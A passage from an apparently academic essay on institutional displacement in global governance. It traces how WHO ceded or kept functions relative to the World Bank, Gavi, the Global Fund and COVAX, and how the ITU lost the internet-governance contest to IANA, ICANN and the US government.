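Gatti argues that a leading organisation's response to a rival depends on whether the rival takes on a core or peripheral task of the organisation, and on whether the rival frames the problem in a way that is consistent with the organisation's own view.

| | Consistent framing | Inconsistent framing |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral task | Collaboration: they work together, with the leading organisation in charge | Cooptation: it draws the rival into its own programme without giving up control |
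| Core task | Coopetition: they divide the work while still competing | Retrenchment: it defends its position or adapts to the rival |

The 1970s saw both collaboration and cooptation. WHO and the Bank ran a joint programme on water and sanitation from 1971 to 1984, completing nearly 200 activities in 86 countries. They also worked together against river blindness in 11 West African countries, with WHO as the main executing agency. In both cases they agreed on the problem, and the Bank's money supported work that WHO wanted.

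The World Bank and WHO disagreed about how to address population growth. WHO's members had decided in 1966 that family planning should be part of ordinary health services, but the Bank's early projects often ignored those services. A 1972 project in Indonesia, for example, paid for buildings, vehicles and non-medical family planning workers. WHO complained that such projects drained resources from health ministries. In 1973 the Bank agreed to include WHO representatives in the teams that prepared its projects and to respect their judgement on health needs. By the mid-1970s WHO was responsible for family planning projects in about 60 countries. Gatti calls this cooptation because WHO kept the Bank's money in the field and redirected some of it towards health services.

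From the 1980s the World Bank also advised governments on health systems, which was WHO's core task, but it framed the work very differently. Gatti's framework predicts retrenchment, which he divides into passive and proactive. In passive retrenchment, as at WHO under Nakajima, an organisation clings to its position while others move to the rival. In proactive retrenchment, it recognises the rival's strength and adjusts its own work to reduce the conflict.

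The framework describes these periods well but explains them less well. Holding on to an old position and adopting the rival's ideas both count as retrenchment, though they are nearly opposite responses. The Bank was much the same rival in 1997 as in 1999, so WHO's response changed mostly because it had a new Director-General. Gatti himself suggests that later research should look at leadership.

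### Brundtland's reforms

In 1998 the Assembly chose Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, to restore WHO's credibility. She merged its scattered planning and fundraising under the slogan "One WHO" and introduced closer checks on managers' spending and results. She also brought in economists to help set priorities. WHO helped found alliances with companies and foundations, including Gavi and the Roll Back Malaria campaign.

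The *World Health Report* of 2000 marked the change in WHO's thinking. It adopted the Bank's emphasis on measurement and cost-effectiveness, and said that governments could not provide every service if services were to reach everybody. A year later, a WHO commission chaired by the economist Jeffrey Sachs called for much more spending on health. WHO had always wanted this, but the commission justified the spending by arguing that countries need good health for economic growth.

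Brundtland had good reasons to use this language. The Bank had shown that finance ministers listened to economic arguments, and health ministers needed help persuading them. The approach also achieved results that earlier Directors-General had not, including the tobacco treaty, which the Bank's economists supported. According to Brown and colleagues, WHO moved towards coordination, planning and leading joint initiatives because the Bank and others had become powerful and it could no longer expect to dominate the field alone.

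WHO's recovery in these years therefore involved a trade-off. Governments took it more seriously and the Bank became a partner again, but WHO no longer offered a distinct alternative to the Bank's account of what health systems were for.

### The return of a common agenda

The Bank was changing too. Critics had attacked the social effects of structural adjustment, and the Bank wrote in its *World Development Report* of 2000/2001 that markets needed institutions to ensure that poor people benefited. It dropped the language of adjustment and began to reconsider its support for user fees.

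In the mid-2000s WHO set up a commission on the social causes of ill health, a subject that the 1978 Alma-Ata conference had emphasised and the Bank had neglected. In 2008 WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, looked back to Alma-Ata and said that governments and lenders had been wrong to move money away from health and education during the debt crises. WHO also promoted universal health coverage, the goal that everyone can get the care they need without financial hardship.

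The Bank has supported universal health coverage since the early 2010s. In 2014, the Bank and WHO published a joint framework for monitoring progress, which they later used to prepare an action plan for Africa. Gatti regards this as coopetition, a mix of cooperation and competition, in which the Bank concentrates on a smaller set of priorities, especially budget support for reducing poverty, while WHO has regained its role as coordinator.

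### Recovery or capture

Gatti concludes that WHO was relatively successful in defending its position. Universal health coverage treats health as a right that should not depend on economic calculations, a view much closer to Alma-Ata than to *Investing in Health*. The Bank adopted universal health coverage as a goal after WHO had promoted it, so by the 2010s the Bank was following WHO's framing. This is evidence against the view that the Bank had permanently captured WHO's ideas.

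On a more sceptical reading, each organisation moved towards the other's position. Universal health coverage concerns health services and how people pay for them. It includes much less on housing, clean water and community control, which made up a large part of the 1978 programme. Private companies may deliver the services, and WHO and the Bank judge progress by measurable indicators. A supporter of *Investing in Health* could accept most of this without believing that health is a right.

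Kanazawa's archival work complicates both readings. She argues that WHO and the Bank produced the new economic approach together. After famine, war and debt hit Africa in 1985, staff at the two organisations discussed health financing more closely. In 1993 the Bank credited WHO as a full partner in preparing *Investing in Health*, although most readers saw the report as the Bank's own. If WHO's experts helped develop the approach, the 2000 report partly continued their earlier work. Early drafts of the 1993 report, with a record of who proposed what, would help settle how much of it came from WHO.

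The periods fall at different places on the scale of displacement.

| Period | WHO's response in Gatti's terms | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Collaboration and cooptation | Close to step 2 on family planning until the 1973 agreement, otherwise none |
| 1980s to 1998 | Passive retrenchment | Step 2 on health financing and reform; step 4 on coordinating the AIDS response, which went to UNAIDS |
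| 1998 to mid-2000s | Proactive retrenchment | Step 3 on how to set priorities and justify spending |
| Since the mid-2000s | Coopetition | Step 2 on large loans; partly back from step 3 on framing |

WHO had more standing under Brundtland than under Nakajima, but less of an independent agenda. Under Nakajima it had lost most of the argument but still had Alma-Ata as its own position. A body can therefore regain its standing as the leader of a field while moving further along the scale, and observers who judge it by its reputation will miss this. The later shift towards universal health coverage is evidence that step 3 can be reversed. The loss of AIDS coordination has lasted longer because UNAIDS had its own mandate, staff and budget.

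### Why the Bank's lead ended

The Bank remained more influential than WHO for roughly 15 years. Around 2005 it was still committing more than $1 billion a year to new health projects (Ruger, 2005, *The Changing Role of the World Bank in Global Health*), but other organisations had started to outspend it. Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank and health* (2008) cites Bank figures showing that health aid had risen from $6 billion to $14 billion in five years, most of it from newcomers such as the Global Fund, the Gates Foundation and new government funds. The Bank had to re-examine its own role, and Ruger (2007), in *Global health governance and the World Bank*, urged it to define that role better in an increasingly crowded field.

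Funding can explain much of the Bank's loss of influence. WHO's budget grew from about $0.8 billion a year in 1998–1999, less than the Bank's average health commitments, to $2.1 billion a year in 2008–2009. The Bank no longer clearly outspent WHO, so the loss does not show that money had stopped mattering.

The view that governments decide also fits the evidence, since rich states favoured the Bank in the 1980s and put their new money elsewhere after 2000. The evidence that the Bank needed WHO's authority is weaker. The Bank valued WHO's medical knowledge and acknowledged its contribution in 1993, but did not need WHO's consent for its largest loans. Poor results and public criticism of structural adjustment probably changed the Bank's policies more than WHO did.

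WHO's larger budget did not restore the Assembly's control, because most of the growth came from voluntary contributions that donors could direct.

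## What moves when new funds are set up beside the body: vaccines, medicines and COVID-19

The World Bank lost its lead in health partly because Gavi and the Global Fund outspent it. Gavi buys vaccines for poor countries, and the Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Unlike the Bank, neither lends money or redesigns whole health systems. Both share WHO's goals and depend on its expertise, so they are milder rivals to it than the Bank was. Their work raises the question of whether WHO loses anything when someone else pays for what it recommends.

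### Gavi and the missing buyers

By the late 1990s, vaccination had stalled in many poor countries, which could not afford the newer vaccines that children in rich countries received. WHO housed the Children's Vaccine Initiative, a joint programme on new vaccines that had little money and closed in 1999.

*The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2025) describes how Gavi took its place. In March 1998 the World Bank brought together international organisations, foundations, campaigners and the heads of vaccine companies. An industry representative asked why companies should invest hundreds of millions of dollars in an AIDS vaccine when nobody was buying existing vaccines for poor countries. The participants concluded that the problem was a market failure, and that the best remedy was to get more countries using vaccines they could not afford or did not prioritise.

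This framing favoured a fund that would buy vaccines. Children also go unvaccinated because clinics lack nurses and refrigerators, but fixing that calls for a different kind of organisation. WHO helped to found Gavi, working on its design with UNICEF, the World Bank and the Rockefeller Foundation. Gavi's board first met in October 1999. A month later a private donor, the Gates Foundation, made Gavi possible by signing a grant of $750 million over five years.

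A government that wants a new vaccine applies to Gavi. Independent experts check whether its health service can manage the vaccine, and if Gavi approves the application, UNICEF usually buys the doses. UNICEF buys only vaccines that WHO has prequalified, which means WHO staff have reviewed the manufacturer's data and inspected its factories to check that the vaccine meets WHO's quality standards. Gavi also relies on WHO's expert group on immunisation to recommend who should receive which vaccine. WHO can therefore keep a vaccine out of Gavi's programme, but Gavi decides which of the recommended vaccines to pay for.

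WHO also works for Gavi as a contractor. Clinton and Sridhar show that Gavi gave WHO $92.6 million in 2012, and since 2011 Gavi has paid WHO for specific results, with Gavi's own staff checking the work. Gavi's board members may not vote on a decision that could bring their organisation money. Gian Luca Burci, then WHO's legal counsel, wrote in 2009 that international organisations were reluctant to treat their constitutional mandates as such a corporate interest. The rule is sensible for a fund, but it prevents WHO from voting on how much Gavi spends on WHO's help with vaccination.

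### The Global Fund

Governments played a larger part in creating and financing the Global Fund. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called for such a fund in 2001, the G8 governments backed him, and its board first met in January 2002. Clinton and Sridhar calculate that governments supplied about 94% of the $29.6 billion it raised by the end of 2013.

In each country, a committee of officials, campaigners, patients and sometimes donors' local staff prepares the application, and independent experts then review it. A donor with staff on the committee can therefore help write an application, monitor the grant and vote on it in Geneva.

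The table combines the seat numbers in the Global Fund's *Constituencies* with those that Gavi publishes.

| | Gavi | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 27 | 20 |
| Donor governments | 5 | 8 |
| Recipient governments or regions | 5 | 7 |
| Foundations | 1, permanently the Gates Foundation | 1, now held by a Gates Foundation official |
| Companies | 2, both for vaccine makers | 1 |
| Campaigners and affected communities | 1 | 3 |
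| WHO | 1 | None: it attends without a vote |
| Others | UNICEF, World Bank, research institutes, 9 independent members | None |
| What it decides | Which vaccines and country applications to fund | How to divide money between countries and which grants to approve |
| What it needs from WHO | Vaccine recommendations, quality checks, help in countries | Treatment guidelines, quality checks on medicines, disease data |

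Poor countries have a large majority in the World Health Assembly but only 5 of Gavi's 27 votes. However, people living with HIV can vote on the Global Fund's board through the seat for affected communities.

### Paying for a vaccine in advance

Gavi's best-known market-framed programme is the advance market commitment, a binding promise by donors to buy a vaccine that companies have not yet developed or do not yet make in sufficient quantity. The idea came from economists, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain that it addresses a bargaining problem. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, buyers can press it to sell at little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will build a factory that is too small, or none at all.

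In 2007 six donors pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Italy promised $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. Gavi's *How it works* sets out the terms of the scheme, which began in 2009.

1. Experts define what the vaccine must do, and an independent committee checks each product against that definition. WHO checks its quality.
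2. A company agrees to supply a fixed number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
3. The company earns a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the target, which is 200 million doses a year.
4. It receives that share as an extra $3.50 on each of its first doses, so that those doses bring in $7.00.
5. After its share runs out, it must go on supplying the vaccine at $3.50 or less until the ten years are over.

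In 2010, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year. Each commitment was 15% of the target and earned the company $225 million from the fund. If the price had stayed at $3.50 throughout, each contract would have worked out as follows.

| | Doses (million) | Price per dose | Revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra payment | 64.3 | $7.00 | 450 |
| Without it | 235.7 | $3.50 | 825 |
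| Ten years | 300 | $4.25 on average | 1,275 |

Contracts for the full 200 million doses a year would have cost $8.5 billion at these prices. The special fund would have covered $1.5 billion, and the other $7 billion would have come from Gavi's general funds and the recipient countries. By choosing this vaccine in 2007, the six donors also influenced how Gavi would spend its general funds for many years.

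Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the scheme, credit the pneumococcal vaccine with reaching more than 150 million children and saving an estimated 700,000 lives. They admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. As a rough test, they compared the vaccine with one against rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. In Gavi countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine did. The comparison is helpful but far from conclusive, because the two vaccines also differed in supply problems and in how much governments wanted them.

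The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000, so the obstacle was price and not a lack of research. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline received 82% of the fund. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, and the scheme included no plan to transfer the technology to manufacturers in developing countries. When one such manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, finally qualified, it offered the vaccine at $2.00 a dose.

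Evaluators working for Gavi confirmed some of this. They found no evidence that the scheme had sped up the development of new vaccines, and they judged it weak at creating price competition. But they found that it increased supply and probably raised coverage and saved lives, although demand might have been high without it.

The argument over price is partly about how much risk to accept. Kremer and colleagues calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2.00 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse, because vaccines save so many lives for their cost. The result depends on what else the saved money would have bought. Both companies kept selling after the price fell to $2.90, which the economists accept as a sign that at least one would probably have taken less at the start.

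WHO supplied the estimate that pneumococcus killed over 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, and it approved the vaccines. Donors and economists chose the disease, the method and the price. WHO had not set vaccine prices before, so it lost no established power. But the scheme entrenched a remedy chosen by outsiders, when the donors could have spent some of the money on factories in developing countries.

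### How WHO changed the policy on bed nets

In malaria control, WHO turned against a market-based policy for distributing insecticide-treated nets, which protect sleeping children from mosquitoes. Around 2000, many donors paid for social marketing, which meant advertising the nets as a brand and selling them at a subsidised price through shops and clinics. Supporters argued that people would value and use a net they had paid for, and that sales would create a lasting trade in nets. Opponents replied that the poorest families would go without, and that there was a reason for public funding because a treated net kills mosquitoes and so protects the neighbours too.

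In August 2007 WHO recommended that programmes aim to cover everyone at risk and distribute long-lasting nets free or at a very low price. It pointed to Kenya, where the government had moved from subsidised sales to mass free distribution. In four Kenyan districts that researchers followed, the share of young children sleeping under a treated net rose from about 7% in 2004 to about 67% in 2006.

A later experiment in Kenya supported WHO's position. The economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas randomly varied the price of nets at clinics for pregnant women. The share of women who took a net was about 60 percentage points lower when nets cost 60 US cents than when they were free. Women who paid were no more likely to use their nets than those who got them free. The charge covered only a tenth of a net's cost, yet it put off most of the women the programme was trying to reach.

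This is good evidence that WHO can still reject a framing that donors have paid to promote, although it had help. The Global Fund had already paid for Kenya's free nets in 2006, so WHO was partly generalising from a policy that a government and a richer fund had tried first. Once WHO had made the recommendation, other countries could cite it when they applied for money to provide free nets.

The *New York Times* reported in February 2008 that WHO's malaria director, Arata Kochi, had warned the Director-General in an internal memo about the Gates Foundation's growing dominance of malaria research. He feared that it would discourage scientists from disagreeing with one another and weaken WHO's role in making policy.

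### The research fund that governments refused

WHO had once run a successful research programme with outside money. *International-Health Research and the Emergence of Global Health* (Weisz and Tousignant, 2019) describes the tropical disease programme that WHO set up in the 1970s with the UN Development Programme and the World Bank as co-sponsors. The programme worked with drug companies and by 1987 claimed 60 products. It also spent 20–25% of its budget on training and research capacity in poorer countries.

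After 2000, donors preferred to fund research through product development partnerships, which bring companies, universities and charities together to develop a drug or vaccine for a neglected disease. The Gates Foundation provided nearly half the money for 14 such partnerships in 2007, according to Weisz (2025), in *The World Health Organization and the Struggle to Coordinate Global Health Research*. Governments of poorer countries and campaigners wanted a more systematic approach. They argued that companies had little reason to work on diseases of the poor, and that patents made many of the medicines they did develop too expensive for poor people.

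An expert group at WHO took up their case in 2012. It proposed a binding convention under which governments would help pay for research as a public good and channel 20–50% of their funding through a shared pool. Since public money would already have covered the research, manufacturers would not need to recover its cost through medicine prices. The group presented this as an addition to the patent system, for use where patents had failed to produce what poorer countries needed.

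The United States opposed the plan, and drug companies campaigned hard against it. WHO's members decided to start smaller, with an observatory to track research spending and six demonstration projects. The observatory did not start work until 2017, and the projects raised only a fraction of the money expected. Negotiators stopped seriously discussing the convention. By 2016 the remaining proposal was a voluntary fund of $100 million a year, which WHO's tropical disease programme would run.

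Governments failed to agree on that too. At the Assembly in May 2016, the United States and Switzerland opposed even a resolution to consider another meeting on the subject, and the talks ended.

In 2017 Japan, Germany and Norway joined the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, in backing a new organisation outside WHO, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which develops vaccines against epidemic diseases. Backers initially pledged $640 million over five years, or $128 million a year, which is more than the annual budget of the fund that WHO's members had just rejected.

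The comparison suggests that control and purpose mattered as well as cost, but the governments that opposed WHO's fund were not the main early donors to CEPI. Epidemics threaten rich countries too, which gives them a reason to pay for CEPI that they do not have for most neglected diseases. Weisz adds that money was scarce after the 2008 financial crisis and that Ebola and other outbreaks drew attention away from reform.

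Donors still choose most of the research, and WHO mainly supplies technical guidance and services. Some former WHO officials told Weisz they now think WHO is most useful in this role, for example in running a registry of clinical trials. Weisz himself thinks that the largest donors have coordinated the system among themselves, although it looks disorganised, and that they resist handing power to anything WHO would manage.

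### COVID-19 and COVAX

In April 2020 WHO, the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, or ACT-Accelerator, with separate branches for tests, treatments, vaccines and health systems. It was not a legal entity, so each participating organisation still answered to its own board. A council of governments gave advice and helped raise money but could not give orders.

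Gavi, CEPI and WHO led COVAX, the vaccine branch, and UNICEF handled much of the delivery. COVAX invited every country to buy vaccines through one pool. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries through a new advance market commitment. Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 Billion Pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* reports that the commitment's first goal was $2 billion, enough to vaccinate health workers and people at high risk.

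| Decision | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Whether a vaccine was good enough for COVAX to supply | WHO, through its emergency approval procedure |
| Which vaccines to order, on what terms | Gavi, under the authority of its board |
| How to divide the doses between countries | WHO and Gavi staff, using WHO's allocation principles; independent experts checked the result |
| How many doses were left to divide | Manufacturers, and governments that bought early or restricted exports |

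The last decision mattered most in 2021. Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often for far more doses than they needed, and COVAX had to wait. It relied heavily on the Serum Institute, whose exports India restricted in March 2021 during a severe wave of infections at home. COVAX had aimed to have 2 billion doses available by the end of 2021, but it didn't deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022.

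Gavi (2024) reports that COVAX had delivered 2 billion doses to 146 countries when it closed at the end of 2023, two years after the original deadline. Gavi estimates that COVAX's vaccines prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer participating countries. But researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries during the first year of vaccination if each country had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people.

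An external evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator, published in October 2022, found that the partners had acted quickly and raised large sums, but that poorer countries and civil society had too little say in the design. It also found that the loose structure left nobody clearly accountable for the overall result. A health minister whose vaccines came late could complain to Gavi, WHO, the manufacturer or the government that had blocked the shipment, and each could reasonably blame another.

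After the pandemic, governments negotiated new rules, the Pandemic Agreement, at WHO but placed the new Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness, at the World Bank. By 2024 the fund had raised close to $2 billion, with the United States and the European Union as its largest donors.

### Lives saved and who answers for the money

Gavi (2025) reports 1.3 billion children immunised and 23 million lives saved since it began, and the Global Fund claims about 70 million lives saved with its partners. Defenders of these funds can cite these totals, but they are the organisations' own estimates, based on models that compare actual deaths with those expected without the programmes. Governments and other donors also paid for part of the work. The real effects could be considerably smaller and still be very large.

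The funds may also have brought in new money instead of taking it from WHO. Clinton and Sridhar credit Gavi with reversing setbacks to vaccination from the 1990s and the Global Fund with addressing AIDS after long neglect.

Another defence, made in *The Private Sector and Gavi*, is that a donor on a board has to state its position in front of other members, who can disagree, whereas a grant to WHO can bypass the organisation's normal decision-making. This is reasonable, but outsiders see less than the board does. Gavi's three largest donors do not publish their views on its decisions, so Clinton and Sridhar found these donors' influence harder to judge than that of the United States at the Global Fund.

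The main complaint about accountability is that people in poor countries are affected by the funds' priorities but have little power to change them. A fund set up to fight three diseases cannot make midwives its priority, even if a country needs them most. In 2014 donors spent more than $14 billion on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria but only a little over $2 billion on health systems in general. Donors partly justify this by saying that governments should pay for their own health systems. Clinton and Sridhar also argue that these partnerships have weakened WHO, because foundations and companies gave their money to partnerships where they had a say on the board.

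### Cuts and proposals to merge

The funds are now losing funding too. At its pledging summit in June 2025, Gavi raised just over $9 billion for 2026–2030 against a target of $11.9 billion, and its board cut its plans to fit a budget of about $10 billion. The same year, the Global Fund cut grants it had already promised, and in November it raised $11.3 billion against a target of $18 billion. A fund that depends entirely on voluntary money can grow faster than WHO, but it has no membership dues to rely on when donors lose interest.

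Gavi's shortfall also tests who sets its standards. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the June summit that Gavi had neglected vaccine safety and would get no more American money until it regained the public's trust. He singled out a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi replied that it chose its vaccines on the recommendations of WHO's expert group. It sided with those experts although it stood to lose one of its largest funders. But it had other donors who agreed with WHO, and a fund whose donors all rejected a WHO recommendation might act differently.

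The cuts have strengthened calls to combine Gavi and the Global Fund, which already share a building in Geneva. Before the cuts, in *Letter to Board Chairs* (2024), board members asked for a temporary joint working group of Gavi, the Global Fund and the Global Financing Facility, a World Bank partnership for the health of women and children. They wanted to know what closer cooperation would achieve and by when, but did not propose a merger.

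Merging Gavi and the Global Fund could reduce overheads and spare health ministries from applying twice, but it would not by itself return anything to WHO. If the merged fund adopted the Global Fund's rules, WHO would lose the vote it now has at Gavi. A smaller fund might also pay WHO less for technical help, so WHO could have more requests from governments and less money to answer them.

### Which functions left WHO

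The decisions that moved were mostly about large sums of money. Gavi and the Global Fund choose which countries' programmes to pay for, and donor-run partnerships choose most of the research on neglected diseases. This counts as step 2 on the scale of displacement in areas where WHO once did the work or tried to, as with its vaccine initiative and the failed research fund. The case for step 2 is weaker for bulk buying and price guarantees, which WHO had never done with such large amounts.

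These functions moved when a few rich donors could start work without every government's consent, and when they could define the task narrowly enough to count the results. Private money was decisive for Gavi, but governments paid for nearly all of the Global Fund and themselves blocked WHO's research fund. The first two views therefore each explain part of the record.

WHO kept the work that depends on many organisations accepting one judgement, such as approving vaccines. If Gavi tested vaccines itself, manufacturers might need a second approval for other buyers, and governments might suspect it of favouring the cheapest product. WHO's approval costs Gavi little, and nearly everyone accepts it. This division, in which the funds provide money and WHO sets standards, matches the third view's prediction. The bed-net policy and Gavi's reply to Kennedy show that WHO's standards can influence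 richer organisations.

WHO's control over this work is less secure than its formal powers suggest. Grants from the Gates Foundation and others have paid for much of the prequalification programme, so some of the funds' main backers also help pay the staff who assess the products. COVAX showed a further limit, because although WHO approved the vaccines and Gavi had money to buy them, neither could obtain doses that manufacturers had sold to other buyers or that governments would not allow to be exported.

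## Whether controlling the technology matters more than money: the ITU and the internet

COVAX had to wait for vaccines because manufacturers and a few governments controlled the doses. Controlling something everybody needs may therefore matter more than having a large budget. The internet is a good test of this because a small group of engineers and one government kept an intergovernmental body from running it, and donations played almost no part.

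The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency in Geneva, and nearly every state is a member. European governments founded it in 1865 to make it easier to send telegraph messages across their borders. It now coordinates the use of radio frequencies and publishes technical standards that let one country's telephone network connect to another's. Companies can join its technical work, but only states vote on its treaties.

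The ITU had good reasons to expect a leading role on the internet. Data travelled over telephone lines, which in most countries belonged to state monopolies that already met at the ITU. The ITU also assigned the country codes for international calls, and managing internet names seemed similar. But it was slow to act. In *Internet Governance*, a speech he gave as the ITU's Secretary-General, Tarjanne (1997) admitted that the organisation and its members had been "guilty" of neglecting the internet.

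### Names, the root and the engineers

Every computer that offers a website has a numerical address, and a domain name is an easier label for it. The root is the master list of all the endings for these names, such as .com, .org and .fr. When somebody types example.org, their internet provider queries a root server to find which computers keep the list of names ending in .org. One of those computers points to the machine that holds the records for example.org, and that machine supplies the address.

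Whoever edits the root can add or delete an ending. The ITU's *Management of Internet Domain Names and Addresses* (2000), a report to its governing council, pointed out that deleting a country's ending would almost amount to disconnecting the country from the internet. Anyone can set up a rival root, but few people would use it. If two roots gave different answers for the same name, their users would reach different websites, so people have a reason to use the same root as everyone else.

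The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the standards that computers follow when they exchange data. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join its discussions. Participants decide by rough consensus, and governments have no votes. Nobody has to adopt the standards, but a company that ignores them will sell products that cannot connect to everyone else's.

Jon Postel, an engineer in California, kept track of the internet's names and numbers for many years. He had proposed the job in 1972 as a graduate student. It grew into a small university office, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), funded by the US government. Irving (1997), in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Irving*, told Congress on behalf of the US Department of Commerce that IANA would need less than $500,000 to operate until the autumn of 1998.

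### Two designs for a network

In the 1980s two sets of standards for connecting computers competed. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department developed TCP/IP, and their network switched to it in January 1983. Committees of the ITU and the International Organization for Standardization developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). National delegates negotiated much of OSI before companies had products to sell.

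Tarjanne described how slowly ITU engineers reached compromises. In one later standard, for example, they divided data into pieces of 48 bytes because that was the average of two rival proposals. He said that by the 1990s it mattered more for a standard to be timely than technically excellent. The TCP/IP engineers had a running network, so they could test a proposal and drop it if it failed.

In *The Great ITU Internet Heist*, an article on the internet industry website CircleID, Anthony Rutkowski claims that governments wrote OSI into a 1988 treaty and that industry wasted billions of dollars on it. Rutkowski took part in some of these events and is openly hostile to the ITU. He gives no source for the billions and treats OSI as the ITU's work alone. But nobody disputes that TCP/IP beat OSI, although from 1990 even the US government required its agencies to ask for OSI when they bought network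 equipment.

Money still mattered earlier, because American research agencies had funded the TCP/IP network for years. But they spent it on a technology, and did not need to give the ITU anything to win the argument over standards.

### The 1997 memorandum

By the mid-1990s one American company, Network Solutions, registered every name ending in .com, .org or .net. From 1995 it could charge $50 a year for each, and many users resented the monopoly. In 1996 Postel proposed new endings to create competition. That autumn IANA and the Internet Society, a non-profit association that supports the IETF, set up an International Ad Hoc Committee to work out a plan. The ITU, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and a trademark association also took part.

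The committee's draft attracted about 6,000 comments. Its final version, published in February 1997, was a memorandum of understanding with five main elements.

- Seven new endings would be available besides .com, .org and .net.
- Competing companies would sell names from a shared database, so that no seller had an ending to itself.
- WIPO would help to settle disputes between trademark owners and people who had registered similar names.
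- A committee of seven organisations, one of them the ITU, would oversee policy.
- The ITU would act as depository, which meant keeping the official text and the list of signatories.

The ITU hosted the signing meeting in Geneva, which drew 150 delegates, according to Satyendra (1997). In his welcome, Tarjanne presented a theory he called "voluntary multilateralism", in which those who wanted to solve a problem would sign up first and settle the details later, so that governments or companies with an interest in delay could not block them. This resembles orchestration with the roles reversed, since outsiders had designed the plan and enlisted the intergovernmental body.

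Tarjanne also acted without waiting for the ITU's member states. In the *Secretary-General’s Remarks* (1997), he told them that he had taken the initiative in agreeing to be depository. According to Irving, some 150 organisations had signed the memorandum by September, but only one government had. This left the ITU with little support from its members if a powerful one objected.

The committee's press release listed IANA and the Internet Society, the engineers' best-known organisations, among the memorandum's first signers (IAHC, 1997). They had invited the ITU to take part, which is hard to reconcile with Rutkowski's description of the memorandum as an attempted takeover by the ITU. Critics had a better case when they complained that the committee was exclusive and had consulted too few companies.

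### How the United States took over the decision

On 1 July 1997 President Clinton directed the Department of Commerce to make the governance of domain names "private and competitive". The next day the department asked the public who should run the system. Among the replies that mentioned the memorandum, more supported it than opposed it. Opinions of the ITU were more divided. Many people thought it was slow and unaccountable, while a sizeable minority thought intergovernmental bodies were a useful check on American domination.

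Snyder, Komaitis and Robachevsky, in *An Extended Timeline with Citations and Commentary*, interpret the request for comments as the United States asserting its own control over domain names. The Internet Society, which had backed the losing plan, published their history. The United States was in a strong position because it had agreements with Network Solutions and IANA, and a direct or indirect role in running half the root servers. The signatories never put the memorandum into effect.

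Postel then showed how much the engineers could do by themselves. On 28 January 1998 he emailed the operators of the root servers that the US government did not run, asking them to copy the root from IANA's machine instead of the one at Network Solutions. Snyder and colleagues write that this effectively moved control of the root to IANA. The change caused an uproar, and on 3 February Postel asked the operators to switch back, saying he had been running a technical test.

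In June the Department of Commerce published its policy, known as the White Paper. It called for a new private non-profit corporation, based in the United States, to manage internet names and addresses. Governments and intergovernmental organisations could advise the corporation but not control it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) took on this role and began work that autumn under an agreement with the department. Postel had submitted a draft of its structure two weeks before he died in October.

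ICANN adopted much of what the memorandum had proposed. Competing companies began selling .com names from a shared database, an idea Network Solutions had once called "unworkable", and ICANN introduced a procedure for trademark disputes based on WIPO's advice. The ITU's allies therefore won much of the argument about how to run the system, but the ITU lost its role in running it. The ITU received a seat on an advisory committee of governments, where 25 to 30 governments and international organisations were active in 2000.

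This is step 2 on the scale of displacement, because another board took decisions that the ITU had tried to share. But the ITU had never run the domain name system, so it lost only a role it had hoped for. Its loss was more real in data network standards, where it had done years of work.

### What decided the contest

| | Network already in use | Engineers | US government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
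| OSI, 1980s and 1990s | No | TCP/IP's designers opposed it | Supported it through purchasing rules | TCP/IP won |
| Memorandum, 1997 | Yes | IANA and the Internet Society signed it | Set it aside | Never took effect |
| Postel's change to the root, 1998 | Yes | Postel acted without warning | Lost control of the root for six days | Postel reversed it |
| ICANN, 1998 | Yes | Postel helped to design it | Created and supervised it | Still runs the system |

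OSI failed despite American support, and the memorandum failed despite the support of leading engineers. Only ICANN had a working network and the backing of both prominent engineers and the US government. Four overlapping episodes cannot show how much each of these advantages mattered, but they are evidence against the simple explanations that the engineers defeated the ITU or that the United States could impose whatever it liked.

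None of the winners relied on donations to the ITU. IANA was cheap to run, and ICANN charges fees to the companies that sell names, so it does not depend on governments' dues. Snyder and colleagues note that the United States supervised IANA's work at ICANN through a zero-dollar contract. The government kept the final say over the root without paying for it, whereas the Gates Foundation has to keep making grants to influence WHO.

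Companies' money had some effect later. In the undergraduate thesis *ICANN See Clearly Now*, Taylor (2017) argues that companies and technical experts gained influence within ICANN because they had the money and knowledge to take part. Taylor also thinks ICANN survived because people had invested in it and grown used to it, which made every alternative look more expensive.

### Attempts to bring the subject back to states

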